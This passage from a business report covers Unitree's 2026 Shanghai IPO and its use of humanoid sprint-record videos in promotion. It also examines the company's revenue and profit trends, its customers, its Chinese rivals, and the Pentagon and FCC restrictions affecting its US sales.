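Unitree applied to join the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. The exchange finished its review in 73 days. The previous record was 88 days, according to Caixin Global's *Humanoid Robot Maker Unitree Advances Toward $618 Million Shanghai IPO* (2026). RTHK's *Strong investor demand as Unitree branches out in IPO* (2026) dates the securities regulator's approval to 1 July.

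| Date in 2026 | Share offering | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | exchange accepts the application | |
| 11 April | | video of the modified H1 at 10 m/s |
| 19 April | | an H1 enters the Beijing half-marathon |
| 25 May | Unitree files an updated prospectus | |
| 1 June | listing committee approves the application | |
| 1 July | regulator approves the registration | |
| 10 August | subscriptions open at 150.80 yuan a share | |
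| 17 August | | video of Superman at 12.66 m/s |
| 19 August | trading begins | |

Unitree used the April sprint to promote itself to investors within seven weeks, whatever its reason for the run. When describing its competitive position in the May prospectus, the company cites the 10 m/s run as the latest in a series of world records for full-size humanoids. That passage mentions neither the possible instrument error nor MirrorMe's earlier run at the same speed.

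There were other reasons to publish in April. MirrorMe had reached 10 m/s in February, and the half-marathon was eight days away.

The Superman video came out even closer to the listing, but too late to affect the price of the new shares. Unitree had set that price a week earlier, and successful subscribers had to pay by 12 August. The Next Web's *Unitree, China's humanoid robot champion, lists in Shanghai on 19 August* mistakenly describes the video as a clip for investors to share "in the days before pricing". The video could still have raised the price at which the shares began trading. It also coincided with the opening of the World Robot Conference in Beijing, an obvious occasion to show a new robot.

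The shares opened at 1,100 yuan, 629 per cent above the offer price, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). Most of that rise can be explained without the effect of a video. The Next Web reports that small investors had applied for more than 8,000 times the shares available to them, and that new Chinese shares gained an average of 233 per cent on their first day of trading in the first half of 2026.

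### Who buys the robots?

Unitree's revenue in 2025 was 1.70 billion yuan (about $250 million), more than four times its 2024 revenue. Humanoids brought in 52 per cent of sales revenue and robot dogs 42 per cent. Most of the rest came from components such as joint motors and hands. Unitree shipped roughly 5,500 humanoids and earned 868 million yuan from them, which works out to about 158,000 yuan ($23,000) per robot.

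Unitree says the main uses of its humanoids are research, software development, education, performances and service work. Its customers include universities, research institutes and technology companies. Sales outside China made up 43.65 per cent of the total in 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*.

Public attention matters a great deal to Unitree's business. The company closely links its rapid growth to the surge of worldwide interest in robots since early 2025, when 16 of its H1 robots danced in the Spring Festival Gala, China's New Year television show. It also warns investors that sales could suffer if that interest fades. For example, it says demand for rented robots could fall, which could force manufacturers to cut prices.

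### Growing sales, shrinking profits

Unitree's growth slowed in 2026 and its profits fell. Adjusted profit in the table is net profit without one-off items. The second-quarter figures are calculated from the company's half-year and quarterly results.

| Period | Revenue, million yuan | Change from a year earlier | Adjusted profit, million yuan | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
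| 2025 | 1,699 | +333% | 591 | +653% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 423 | +68% | 40 | −53% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 729 | +39% | 204 | −6% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 665 | +70% | 105 | −17% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 1,817 | +56% | 349 | −19% |

Unitree blames the fall in first-quarter profit on research, which cost 38 million yuan more than a year earlier, and on promotion, including its martial arts show at the 2026 Gala. It says it did the promotion to respond to public interest in humanoids and strengthen its brand. This is the closest it comes to explaining its public demonstrations, though it was not talking about the sprint.

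The sales figures don't show an obvious benefit from the April video. Revenue grew more slowly in the quarter after its release than in the quarters on either side. This is weak evidence, since a university may take months to order a robot, and many other things affect sales.

The latest results, from 28 October, continue the pattern of higher sales and lower profits. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports that research spending in the third quarter was three and a half times that of a year earlier, mainly because of AI models, computing power and new staff. Selling costs for the first nine months tripled, from 76 million to 230 million yuan. Gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was 51 per cent in the third quarter, compared with 60 per cent in 2025.

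Some headlines instead reported a 271 per cent rise in net profit for the nine months. That figure is misleading because a one-off charge of 349 million yuan for employee shares had reduced the 2025 profit. On 29 October Unitree's shares traded at 666 yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). That was well below their opening price but more than four times what the first investors had paid.

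### What can a sprint sell?

The benefit of a speed record probably depends on the buyer. People who hire robots for stage shows or trade fairs are paying for spectacle, and a famous robot draws a bigger crowd. A school may also prefer a robot that its students have seen on television.

A research laboratory has more technical reasons to care about the record, because it buys a robot to test its own programs and wants strong motors and a frame that survives falls. The sprint is good evidence that Unitree can build such a machine, but weaker evidence about the model the laboratory will receive. Inami and colleagues' G1, for example, overheated in early sprints.

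Service companies learn the least from the sprint, since a robot that guides visitors doesn't need to run at 10 m/s. But Unitree needs many more buyers, because it aims to ship 10,000 to 20,000 robots in 2026, two to four times the 2025 figure, according to CnTechPost. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, expects the big breakthrough in robot software to take another two or three years. Until then, Unitree has to sell its robots mainly on their physical abilities, and running fast is an easy way to show them.

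Unitree assigned 2.02 billion of the 4.20 billion yuan planned for its investment projects to AI models for robots, and 1.11 billion to the robots' bodies. It is therefore advertising its strongest technology while putting the largest share of the new money into AI models, where it is weaker.

A record also lets Unitree impress customers while revealing little that rivals could copy. The company says it has applied for relatively few patents to keep technical information secret, and in January 2026 it held only 20 Chinese invention patents. Its silence about the modified H1's motors fits this policy.

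### Can customers buy the racing H1?

Customers cannot order the robot from the April video as a standard product. The H1 that Unitree sells is lighter and a third as fast. Unitree has not offered the racing parts for sale or said whether they will appear in a later model.

Even the standard H1 has become a minor product. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree's prospectus, updated in July, named the G1, H2 and R1 as its main humanoids on sale, but not the H1. In 2023, when the H1 was Unitree's only humanoid, the company earned just 3 million yuan from humanoids. Sales rose sharply after the smaller G1 arrived in 2024.

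The sprint works much like a carmaker's racing programme. It promotes the brand, and some of the engineering may reach ordinary products, but customers buy a different robot from the one that raced. After its 12.41-second run at the August Games, Unitree said it had been concentrating on its mass-produced robots, which suggests that racing and production compete for the same people and machines.

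### Rivals and state-backed contests

The modified H1's run was part of a rivalry between several Chinese makers. MirrorMe, a much smaller company, drew international coverage by reaching 10 m/s first. Honor won the half-marathon in April, and X-Humanoid won the 100 metres in August. A record can quickly make a new company known, and an established maker that doesn't publish one risks appearing to have fallen behind.

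Government-backed events add to the pressure by having makers compete in public on a set date and ranking the results. China treats humanoids as a strategic industry, and state television has covered and organised robot contests. Unitree's G1 was the only model in the fighting event of a state broadcaster's robot competition in May 2025. In its prospectus, Unitree says it won 11 medals at that year's Games, more than any other company, and presents them as proof of performance and reliability. One was for the G1's win in the 100-metre hurdles, in 33.71 seconds.

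A company can sell the most robots without holding speed records. Unitree accounted for 32.4 per cent of humanoid shipments worldwide in 2025, but two research firms cited by 胡 put its Chinese rival AgiBot ahead in the first half of 2026. AgiBot holds none of the sprint records. Its best-known feat is a 100-kilometre walk from Suzhou to Shanghai, which showed endurance, and that is closer than sprinting to what an employer would want.

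The makers are also competing for investors. AgiBot, Leju and EngineAI are preparing their own share offerings, according to The Next Web. Unitree also warns in its prospectus about larger newcomers with more experience of mass production, including carmakers, electronics companies and Tesla.

### The US restrictions

Two American decisions in the summer of 2026 made it harder for Unitree to turn its fame into sales abroad. On 8 June the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that it believes aid China's military, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). The list names 188 companies, including Alibaba and the carmaker BYD.

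The listing does not ban private customers from buying Unitree's robots. B2B News (2026) reported that the Pentagon would soon be unable to contract directly with listed companies, and that limits on purchases through third parties would follow in June 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the list as mainly a disclosure requirement but says it may lead other agencies to act. Listed companies can ask the Pentagon to remove them.

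On 28 July the US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), went further and stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and robot dogs. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC cited a finding by national security agencies that foreign powers could spy on Americans through such robots or take control of the robots remotely, and that relying on foreign suppliers was itself a risk.

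Shops can still import and sell humanoid robot models that the FCC had already authorised, and owners can keep using their robots, although the headline of CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) suggests a complete ban. The rule applies to every foreign country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that it is widely understood to target China. Reuters, cited by Ma, reported that many non-Chinese suppliers were likely to receive exemptions.

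China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory, demanded its immediate withdrawal and threatened "resolute countermeasures". According to Ibrahim and Chan, Beijing has also objected to the Pentagon's accusations. Unitree describes itself on its website as a civilian robotics company.

The immediate damage to Unitree is limited. The United States provided 13.3 per cent of its revenue in 2025, or about 225 million yuan, and the G1, H2 and R1 already had FCC authorisation. But Unitree told investors that future models could be shut out of the American market, and that the FCC might later withdraw the existing authorisations.

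If Unitree turned Superman into a product, it would need an exemption to sell the robot in the United States. That exemption would have to come from the Pentagon, which also put Unitree on its military list. Both restrictions still appeared to be in force at the beginning of December 2026, and there was no sign that Unitree had obtained an exemption or left the list.
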